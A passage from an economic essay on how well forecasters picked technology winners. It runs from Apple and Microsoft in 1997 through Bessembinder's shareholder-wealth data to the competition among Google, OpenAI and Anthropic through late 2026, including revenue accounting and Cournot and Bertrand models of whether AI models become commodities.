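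Amelio bought NeXT, the software company that Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs had started after leaving, because Apple needed a new operating system. By July 1997 the board had removed Amelio, and Jobs soon took over. On 6 August he announced that Microsoft would buy $150 million of non-voting Apple shares. That was a small sum compared with the more than $1 billion Apple still held in cash and securities. Microsoft's promise to keep making Office for the Mac for five years mattered more, since few businesses would buy a computer that could not run it. In return, Apple settled a patent dispute and made Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser. Judge Jackson later found that Microsoft had threatened to cancel Office for the Mac to get Apple to favor its browser, so the deal was also part of Microsoft's campaign against Netscape.

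Two months later, Michael Dell, the founder of the computer maker Dell, was speaking to several thousand technology executives in Orlando when someone asked what he would do with Apple. He said he would "shut it down and give the money back to the shareholders" (Elmer-DeWitt, *Dell vs. Apple*, 2007). Dell said in 2011 that people had misconstrued his answer and that he had at first refused to give one (iClarified, *Michael Dell on His 'I'd Shut Down Apple' Quote*, 2011).

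The remark was poor financial advice even in 1997. Apple's assets exceeded its debts by about $1.2 billion on paper, while investors valued the company at between $2 billion and $3 billion. Closing it would have returned about half of what shareholders could get by selling their shares. Investors evidently thought Apple had some chance.

Bernoff maintains that his forecast was the right one to make, even though it proved false, because Apple's recovery needed a series of unlikely events. Apple had to buy NeXT, put Jobs in charge, sell a strange new computer called the iMac, succeed with a music player and take control of mobile phones away from the network operators. If each step had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But by the end of 2025 Apple's shares were worth more than a thousand times their price on the day of Dell's remark. A 3% chance of a thousandfold gain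 is worth about thirty times the amount invested, so a forecaster could have expected Apple to fail and still have found its shares cheap. However, nobody in 1997 could have known how large the gain would be.

Investors doubted Apple for years after Jobs returned. In April 2003, when the iPod was already on sale, they valued the company at little more than the $4.5 billion it held in cash and securities.

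### How the iPhone made money from the internet

Quartz recounts that Bill Gates described a pocket computer connected to the internet, the "wallet PC", in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*. It would handle email, show maps, find its position by satellite and store hundreds of photographs. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. In the meantime, investors had bet on other makers of pocket devices. Palm, which made electronic organisers, was worth $53 billion at the end of its first day on the stock market in March 2000, when Apple was worth about $21 billion. Hewlett-Packard bought Palm in 2010 for $1.2 billion. Fortune also bet on phones when it chose Nokia. These forecasters identified a valuable layer but chose the wrong firms.

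Apple profited from the internet without having to pay for it. Mobile operators built the networks, and other companies created most of the websites and programs that made the iPhone worth having. These complements let Apple charge far more for the phone than its parts cost. In its 2025 financial year, Apple took in $210 billion from iPhones, about half its revenue.

In July 2008, Apple opened the App Store, which for most owners was the only way to add programs to the iPhone. Apple kept 30% of the price of programs and of most digital goods sold inside them, though it later cut the rate for small developers. This was close to the toll that Time had expected Microsoft to collect. Apple could collect it because sellers could not bypass its store, and Microsoft had no such control over the web. But Apple took no commission on physical goods, such as a book bought from Amazon on an iPhone, and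 courts and regulators have since loosened its control of digital payments.

When Michael Dell agreed in 2013 to take his own company private for $24.4 billion, Apple was worth $417 billion (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013, *Michael Dell eats his words*). An investor could profit from Apple's rise without foreseeing it in 1997. Someone who waited until the first iPhones went on sale in June 2007 to buy Apple shares had about sixty times their money by the end of 2025.

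### The most valuable technology companies

The table ranks American technology companies, excluding telephone and cable companies, by approximate market value. The last column is as of the end of 2025, which is also the latest date covered by the newest study of shareholder wealth.

| | End of 1997 | End of March 2000 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft, $155 billion | Microsoft, $550 billion | Nvidia, $4.5 trillion |
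| 2 | Intel, $115 billion | Cisco, $530 billion | Apple, $4.0 trillion |
| 3 | IBM, $100 billion | Intel, $440 billion | Alphabet (Google), $3.8 trillion |
| 4 | Hewlett-Packard, $65 billion | Oracle, $220 billion | Microsoft, $3.6 trillion |
| 5 | Cisco, $55 billion | IBM, $210 billion | Amazon, $2.5 trillion |

Prices have changed considerably since. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion on 20 November 2026, after its record weekly fall, while Amazon was still worth roughly $2.5 trillion in July, according to Glodek. Carlson (2026), in *It's a Concentrated World*, counted twelve S&P 500 companies worth at least $1 trillion in September.

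Only Microsoft appears in all three columns, but every company in the last column except Google already existed in 1997. Those four account for about four fifths of the column's total value. This weakens the idea that the internet's winners could not have been identified in 1997 because they did not exist yet. Three of the five were on the stock market by the middle of that year. Nvidia, which was still private, made graphics chips for computer games and had nearly run out of money before a new chip sold well late in 1997.

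The companies existed in 1997 but had not yet built most of what later made them valuable. Apple had no phone, Amazon had no cloud business and Nvidia had no chips for AI. At the end of that year, Apple and Amazon together were worth about $3 billion, a twentieth of Hewlett-Packard's value. Someone who bought a little of every listed technology company then would have owned three of the five winners without having to pick them.

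### How few companies made shareholders rich

Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, has measured how unusual such companies are. For every company on the American stock market since 1926, he calculates how many dollars its shareholders gained beyond what they would have earned from Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. If $100 million of a company's shares grows to $112 million in a year, and the same money in Treasury bills would have grown to $104 million, he counts the extra $8 million as wealth the company created.

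*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026), the newest edition, covers 29,081 companies up to the end of 2025. Together they created $91 trillion in shareholder wealth, and 46 of them account for half of it. In the earlier edition, which ended in 2016, 89 companies accounted for half. Half of the $48 trillion created from 2017 to 2025 came from 13 companies. IFA, an investment adviser, lists the five largest creators of the century as Apple ($5.0 trillion), Nvidia ($4.6 trillion), Microsoft ($4.0 trillion), Alphabet ($3.6 trillion) and Amazon ($2.3 trillion). These are the same five companies as in the table's last column, and they created 21% of the century's total.

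The study's best-known result is that 1,082 companies, under 4% of the total, account for all the net wealth. Nearly 11,000 others also beat Treasury bills, but their gains only offset the $10.7 trillion that the remaining 17,197 companies lost. The top 1,082 companies made about 90% of all gains before losses are subtracted.

The results also depend on share prices on the last day of 2025. Nvidia later lost about $1.5 trillion in value, a third of the wealth the study credits it with. The lists also identify winners only in hindsight, and *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) quotes Bessembinder's warning that finding these stocks in advance is very different. The typical stock in the study lost about 7% over its whole life on the market, so picking a losing stock was normal, in 1997 as in other years.

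### How much went to users

Shareholders' gains are only part of what a technology is worth. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He was estimating "Schumpeterian" profits, which a company earns by innovating, above a normal return on its capital. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises his paper.

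Nobody can observe the benefit of every innovation, so Nordhaus worked from economic statistics. When a new method lowers the cost of making something, the innovator can keep the saving as profit or pass it on in lower prices. Profits rose very little when productivity grew quickly, which suggests that innovators usually didn't keep much of the saving. Nordhaus estimated from this relationship that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and that competition then eroded their extra profit by about 20% a year.

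At that rate, the innovator's share falls from 7% to 3.6% after three years and below 1% after ten, while users keep the benefit of the lower cost. Over all the years, the innovator gets about 2.2% of the total, with later years discounted by 9% a year because money now is worth more than money later.

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) applied the result to the dot-com bubble. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold might expect to get rich at today's gold price, forgetting that the price would collapse once gold was easy to make. Nordhaus thought investors in internet shares had made the same mistake. The carriers, for example, planned to sell vastly more capacity without allowing for how far its price would fall.

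The 2.2% is an average over the whole economy. It is calculated as if all productivity growth were innovation, including improvements that came from public research or that no company could have owned, which makes the innovators' share look smaller. The data also end in 2001, before Google, Apple and Amazon earned most of their profits. If the $19.5 trillion that the five largest companies created for shareholders were only 2.2% of the benefit, the total benefit would be nearly $900 trillion, more than seven years of world output. That suggests these companies kept more than the average innovator, although output statistics barely include the value of free services such as search.

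Surveys can estimate that missing value. For their 2019 paper, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free services for a year. The median answer for all search engines was about $17,500. Google's American revenue at the time was roughly $190 per internet user, about 1% of that. People may exaggerate in such surveys, and losing every search engine is much worse than losing Google alone. But even if the true value were only a tenth as large, Google's revenue would equal about a ninth of it.

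## AI providers since 2022: which expectations have already failed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The time since then is about as long as the gap between Morgan Stanley's list of internet stocks and Fortune's. Nobody yet knows who will earn lasting profits from AI, but enough time has passed to check several confident judgements about which companies were ahead and which had already lost.

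### Google after ChatGPT

ChatGPT made Google look slow. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in 2017. The much smaller OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The next day people noticed a false statement about a space telescope in an advertisement for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 8%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

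Many people concluded that Google had missed its chance and that chatbots would take its searches and the advertising beside them. They had some good evidence. Bard was worse than ChatGPT, and no company clearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023. Google also seemed to have the same conflict as Barnes & Noble, because a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links.

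They were right about Google's position in early 2023 but wrong that it would last. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 60 on 17 November 2026, behind only one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Google released Gemini 4 Neon later that month. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that Neon has been well received and is quietly taking market share.

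Google's search advertising revenue grew from about $162 billion in 2022 to nearly $200 billion in 2024, while Bing remained a minor search engine. Alphabet's share price tripled between the day of the sell-off over Bard and the end of 2025, while the S&P 500 rose by about two thirds.

In the terms used for the dot-com forecasts, this was a firm error, and also a price error for anyone who sold the shares. Google had its own chips, large profits, many of the field's best researchers and products with billions of users. Teece's theory implied that the owner of those assets would have the advantage once others could copy the technology. The theory fit Microsoft's win over Netscape but not Barnes & Noble's loss to Amazon, so a forecaster in 2023 needed a further reason to expect it to hold for Google. One reason was that Google's assets suited the new product, whereas Barnes & Noble's warehouses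 had not suited online bookselling.

### The leaked memo of May 2023

On 4 May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal Google memo under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The investor Warren Buffett uses "moat" to mean an advantage that keeps competitors away for a long time. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, who had circulated the memo inside the company in early April. Sernau argued that Google was losing its edge to the many people improving freely available models, rather than to OpenAI or any other company. Most of them worked from LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with researchers and that then leaked to the public.

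Sernau's case rested partly on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way of adapting a model to a new task while training far fewer numbers. A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers. LoRA keeps the numbers in each grid fixed during training, trains two thin strips of numbers instead, and adds their product to the grid. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two strips eight numbers wide hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. With so little to train, a hobbyist could adapt LLaMA on a single graphics card.

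In March 2023, researchers from several American universities adapted LLaMA for about $300 to make Vicuna. When they had GPT-4 grade the answers, Vicuna scored more than 90% as high as ChatGPT. But three weeks after the leak, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained to imitate ChatGPT mostly picked up its style. Human raters liked their answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning the models were hardly better than before the imitation training, except on tasks that the training examples covered.

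Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, as did other researchers they asked. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that summer that he thought the memo was real but rejected its conclusions.

Sernau was wrong about who would catch up with OpenAI. Anthropic and Google, which keep their models closed and spend heavily on training, did so before any free model. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading model a score of 58 on its index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Kimi was the best open-weight model, though its weights were released later. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12 when it introduced a new version of the index, the first to consist mostly of private tests. Developers can't train a model on questions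 they have never seen, so familiarity with public questions may partly explain why the earlier gap was smaller. Scores are also rising so fast that a large gap in points can represent a short delay. Raschka calculated that Kimi was still only about three months behind in December.

Sernau also expected that people would not pay for a restricted model once a comparable free one existed. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth", 2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. Many of them could have used a free model for the same work, though few would have known how to run one.

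The memo's title was more accurate than its argument. OpenAI did lose its lead, and paying customers are not a moat if serving them costs more than they pay. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue for the quarter. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even.

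### OpenAI, Microsoft and the business market

The belief that OpenAI and Microsoft had secured the business market was more an assumption than a forecast, and few people attached a date or a number to it. The evidence for it was strong in 2023. OpenAI had the best model, and Microsoft sold it through its cloud, Azure, to companies that already used Windows and Office. In November 2023 Microsoft began selling Copilot, an assistant inside Office, for $30 per user a month. That month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

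Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that OpenAI received 50% of what companies spent on language models in 2023 and Anthropic 12%. By the end of 2025, it put OpenAI's share at 27% and Anthropic's at 40%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and benefits if others believe Anthropic is winning, so these estimates are weak evidence on their own.

Anthropic disclosed better figures before its IPO. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, and about 250 of them brought in at least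 $10 million (Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

Anthropic concentrated on businesses earlier than its rivals, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) gives this as the main reason for Anthropic's lead. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* names its programming tool, Claude Code, and wider business adoption as main causes of the company's growth in early 2026.

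Microsoft's distribution did not protect OpenAI as it had once helped Internet Explorer. People in 2023 correctly saw that this distribution was strong, but they assumed that Microsoft would always use it for OpenAI. Microsoft owned Internet Explorer and used it to help defend Windows, whereas OpenAI was a supplier, and Microsoft could earn money from Azure and Office with any model that customers liked. In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Claude models in Copilot, and two months later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

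Anthropic's customers could leave quickly too. By Franzen's account, usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers had made no long-term commitment. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. This growth shows how easily businesses can buy more, and most of these customers could also easily cut their spending.

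Anthropic has much less freedom with its own suppliers. Some of its contracts with them require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, and must pay $70 billion of that before September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

OpenAI is still competing for these customers. It told Forlini that its annualized business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has expanded its partnerships with Amazon's cloud division and the software company Salesforce, and reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor.

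### Why the two companies' revenue figures differ

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, by Huxiu's figures, but the two companies count sales through partners differently. In an example from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net reporting. Both methods follow American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the service.

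Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 of the $100, and running the model costs the AI provider $50.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, as an expense | $20 | – |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

A provider looks larger if it reports revenue gross and more efficient if it reports revenue net, but its profit is the same either way. In September 2026 journalists widely reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $70 billion. Mills explains that this figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales for investors using Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, the rate was $50 billion.

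The ratio between those two figures, 1.4, allows a rough correction, assuming partner sales made up the same share of OpenAI's business in both quarters.

| Revenue in 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI, as reported | OpenAI, by Anthropic's method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April to June | 11.5 | about 7 | about 9.5 |
| July to September | 17.0 | about 10 | about 14 |

After the correction, Anthropic still leads in the third quarter, but by about a fifth instead of 70%. Much of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers. The assumption that OpenAI would keep the business market has therefore failed under either method, but total revenue doesn't show that Anthropic is "dominating" that market, as Landymore puts it.

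A company usually calculates its annual revenue rate by taking its revenue for a recent period, sometimes as short as a month or even a day, and extending it to a full year. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic's annual rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, about twice its revenue for that year. For a company growing that fast, the rate is a better guide to its current size than the past year's revenue, but it assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest pace.

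### OpenAI's forecasts about itself

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion both at the end of November 2026 and two months earlier. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts this about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies it had expected a little over $60 billion. Huxiu reports that in October OpenAI expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would have required growth of at least 40% in one quarter.

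That expectation had some basis, because GPT-6, released in September, had been popular and revenue had just grown by almost 50% in one quarter. But early testers disliked its successor, GPT-6.2, which came out on 17 November. One of them, the developer Theo Browne, said he preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. By Huxiu's figures, GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9% of spending on models through APIs, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. GPT-6.2 can't explain the whole stall, because OpenAI didn't release it until the seventh week of the quarter.

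OpenAI also misjudged its costs. It now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Huxiu says this is 80% more than the company forecast at the start of the year, so the original forecast was about $25 billion. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't about to run out of money. But it has cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

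OpenAI's managers could see sales figures that no outsider could, and were still wrong about revenue only weeks ahead. Cisco's managers had equally good access to their own orders in 2000. Internal sales data shows what customers have bought so far, but not how they will react to the company's next product, competitors' products or a change in their own finances.

### Evans's judgements of February 2026

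In February 2026, Evans compared chatbots with browsers and described the leading models as almost equivalent. He wrote that they overtook one another every few weeks, and that he knew of no way for one company to build a lead that the others could never match. The table shows how quickly the scores changed that autumn on the Artificial Analysis index, which weights office work, coding, science and general knowledge equally. Anthropic's newest score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

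| Best model from | 27 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

Google gained ten points in three weeks. A ranking made in late October would have placed it well behind the other two companies, and would have been out of date before the end of November. In November, first-place Anthropic led third-place Google by five points, which equals the improvement from a single upgrade, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

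Models with similar average scores can differ a great deal in particular jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but judged Astra bad at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could therefore reasonably choose different providers.

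The models also differ in price. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, more than any of the other 72 models with a listed cost, and took an average of 44 minutes. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as OpenAI's best model in October, at about 15% of that model's cost per task. That saving could matter more than eight points on the index to a customer with thousands of routine tasks.

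Evans was right that the leaders would keep overtaking one another, but "equivalent" was too strong a word, at least for programmers and other heavy users. They noticed the weaknesses of GPT-6.2 within days, even though it ranked second on the index. Their reaction also supports Evans's larger point, because customers who can leave a disappointing model so quickly are not locked in.

He also judged that Anthropic had "close to zero consumer awareness" and no consumer product or strategy. Web traffic at the time supported him. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that in January 2026 ChatGPT had about 65% of visits to chatbot websites, down from 87% a year earlier, while Gemini's share had risen from 6% to more than 21% and Claude had about 2%. In June, Nate Elliott of the research firm Emarketer still thought that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according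 to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

That description is harder to defend now. Sacra reports that customers who spent at least $100,000 each supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The rest was roughly $9 billion, or about $230 per customer, close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month. Some of these customers must be freelance programmers and small firms, so their number doesn't directly measure consumer awareness. But a company with tens of millions of small customers is no longer unknown to the public, even if ChatGPT has a far larger audience.

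Evans was also describing the present rather than predicting that Anthropic would fail. A reader could still have drawn the wrong conclusion, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within months, while most consumers were still using other products. OpenAI did have more users, but that lead turned out to be a poor guide to revenue.

### Betting on the best model

People also bet on which company will have the best model. Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, has settled such bets by the rankings on LMArena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In early August 2025, traders gave OpenAI roughly a 75% chance of ranking first at the end of the month, because it was about to release GPT-5. Within hours of the release on 7 August, OpenAI's chance had fallen below 20%, and Google ranked first at the end of the month.

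An outcome with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, so one losing favourite does not prove that the traders were bad forecasters. A fair test would compare the odds with the results over dozens of months. These markets also cover something narrower than business success. A company can lead LMArena for a month without gaining many paying customers, and Anthropic built its revenue lead during a period when Google often held first place there.

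### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares cost $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares were 45% above that price, and the company was worth around $2.2 trillion.

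Investors who backed Anthropic in 2023, against the general view that OpenAI had won, have made a great deal of money. Someone buying in December 2026 has to be right about much more, because the offer price was already about 42 times Anthropic's revenue for the previous twelve months. That is close to the 44 times sales at which investors valued Netscape in 1995, and it would be higher under OpenAI's accounting method, because Anthropic reports its revenue gross. Anthropic is growing much faster than most companies of its size ever have, but its growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to 48% in the third.

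### What changed and what did not

The ranking of the leading AI providers and their shares of the business market have changed a lot since 2022, and may change again. Axios warned in June that Anthropic's lead could also be "fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its expansion.

The group of leading AI companies has hardly changed since 2023. On 4 May 2023, the day the memo leaked, the White House held a meeting on AI with the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made the three highest-scoring models of November 2026, while Microsoft has relied mainly on other companies' models. The rankings below the top three have changed more. Inflection, a well-funded start-up, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Meta, whose models were the basis for much of the work that impressed Sernau, fell behind.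 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, were both founded in 2023 and now make some of the best open-weight models.

Forecasters have therefore been much better at naming the leading group than at ranking its members. An investor who bought equal stakes in Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023 would have avoided every firm error described above, although the public could buy shares only in Google.

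However, three and a half years of stability is weak evidence about the next ten. AOL, Yahoo and Excite were already leading internet companies in 1996 and still had some of the largest audiences in 2000, but Excite's owner went bankrupt in 2001.

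## The argument that AI models will become a commodity

Benedict Evans thinks AI providers will end up selling cheap infrastructure while other companies earn the profits, unless something happens that nobody can foresee yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their lead for another ten years and still earn little from their models.

### Why models may be unlike Windows

Evans bases this forecast on three claims. The first is that models have no network effects like the one that protected Windows. People who use a program built on an AI model don't know or care which model it uses, just as Snapchat's users don't care whose data centres it runs in. The second is that rivals keep matching one another because they use mostly the same science and training data. Finally, he expects other companies to build most of the applications, because most people need a product designed for their task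 rather than an empty chat box, and no AI provider can design all of those products.

If all three claims are true, AI providers will resemble cloud companies and mobile networks, which sell something essential but have little influence over what customers build with it. Evans explains this using a history professor's definition of power as the ability to make people do something they don't want to do. Microsoft could make programmers write for Windows even if they disliked it, whereas a programmer who dislikes OpenAI can use Anthropic or Google.

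A product can avoid becoming a commodity even without network effects. Oracle's customers gained little from one another, but they kept paying because moving a database was hard. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may likewise make it hard for users to switch. There would be a true network effect if a model kept learning from its users after release, so that the most popular model also improved fastest. Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that Google had this advantage in search because every search helped improve the results, whereas language models learn mostly from a fixed and largely public body of text. But providers also train on their customers' conversations and corrections, which rivals can't buy.

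Rivals can get some of that benefit through distillation, training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. No court has ruled on the accusation. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, doubts that copying works well for long tasks, because the copy learns what the original does when things are going well but not how it recovers from mistakes. Even if mistakes are rare, one is likely to occur somewhere in a long task, and the copy then has no example to follow. Providers also hide much of their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material for a copier. Taboga considers it an open question how long private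 data will protect the leaders.

### The evidence from mobile networks

Evans finds mobile networks the most useful comparison. The data they carried grew from roughly 3 exabytes in 2010 to around 2,000 in 2025 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), while the index of telecoms shares that Evans plots beside it stayed roughly flat.

The two businesses have similar pricing problems. Each extra bit or token costs something to deliver. (A token is the unit of text providers measure, about three quarters of an English word.) Customers can't easily tell how many tokens a task will need, and the number is a poor measure of what the result is worth to them. When smartphones overwhelmed the networks around 2010, operators had to limit use and replace their price plans, and settled on capped monthly bundles. Evans thinks AI providers are at the same stage. They can charge a lot while computing power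 is scarce, but he doubts they will be able to once supply catches up.

Mobile networks were a better investment than their flat share prices suggest. Telecoms companies have typically paid annual dividends of 4% to 5% of their share price, so investors earned a modest return. Governments also affected operators' profits by charging them for radio spectrum and capping some of their prices. Narayanan and Kapur mention that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation, rather than the economics of infrastructure, for how little of the value they created railroads, electricity companies and telecoms companies kept. If he is right, the history of mobile networks is weaker evidence about an industry that governments have not regulated in this way.

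Most countries have only three or four mobile operators. If these operators can earn only ordinary returns with so few competitors, a market with few AI providers may not produce high profits either.

### Why a few sellers may or may not earn a profit

A hypothetical market shows how much depends on the way firms compete. Suppose buyers purchase Q units of AI computing when the price is P = 10 − Q, so they buy 4 units at a price of 6, or 8 units at a price of 2. Each unit costs 2 to produce, and all sellers offer the same quality.

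Economists have two standard models of such a market. In one, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers will buy the total. With four firms, each produces 1.6 units. If the other three together sell 4.8, the price is 5.2 minus the fourth firm's output. After the unit cost of 2, the firm's profit per unit is 3.2 minus its output, so its total profit is highest when it produces 1.6. The market price is then 3.6, and the margin is 44% of the price.

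In the other model, named after Joseph Bertrand, firms set prices and can serve every customer. If all four firms charge 3.60 and earn 2.56 each, a firm that cuts its price to 3.59 takes the whole market and earns 10.19. Its rivals then undercut it in turn, and the price falls to the cost of 2.

| Sellers | Price if they compete on quantity | Margin | Profit per seller | Price if they compete on price |
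|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.00 | 67% | 16.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 57% | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 44% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 27% | 0.53 | 2.00 |

Four firms can therefore earn a 44% margin or no margin with the same customers and costs. Knowing that AI will have four large providers isn't enough to predict whether they will be profitable.

Narayanan and Kapur think model sales fit Bertrand's assumptions unusually well. The leading models are similar, and hundreds of public tests make the similarity easy to see. The providers have similar costs and sell to the whole world, so none has a protected region like a railroad's. Customers can switch easily, and cheaper models just behind the frontier make it hard for the leaders to jointly keep prices high.

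But a firm that cuts its price can take the whole market only if it has enough computing power to serve it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best available, and soon stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't meet demand. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that when firms must build capacity before they set prices, the result can be the same as in Cournot's model. AI companies have to order chips and data centres well ahead, which favours higher margins during a shortage. If they build too much, each has a reason to undercut the others to fill its spare capacity, as the long-distance carriers did.

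Training costs complicate Bertrand's prediction. Suppose each firm in the example must also spend 3 on training a model. If firms compete on quantity, three firms make a profit of 1 each, and a fourth would make all of them lose money. If they compete on price, even two firms would each lose the 3 they spent on training, so one would eventually have to leave the market and the other could charge 6. Prices near cost are therefore hard to sustain unless some sellers have another reason to stay. Google and Meta have one, because their models also support advertising and other products. OpenAI and Anthropic may have to compete with companies that don't need to make money from models.

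### The comparison with cloud computing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to have three or perhaps four large providers that earn good profits. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared it to cloud computing, where the cost of entry keeps the number of companies small. A newcomer with $100 billion to invest would also need to match the existing companies' skills, and its entry would reduce profits. Amodei used Cournot's model of competition among a few firms to argue that margins would not fall to zero. He also said that models differ from one another more than cloud services do, since even models that are good at programming are good at different kinds of it.

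Evans agrees that costs may limit the number of sellers. He told a London conference in May 2025 that access to huge amounts of capital was the AI labs' only moat (Fortune, 2025). He has since compared AI with airliners and advanced chips, where each generation costs more to develop and dozens of manufacturers have dwindled to one or two. The cost of a leading chip factory doubled about every four years. Computing power is already becoming concentrated in a few companies that have the money for it. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had published Google's leaked memo, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

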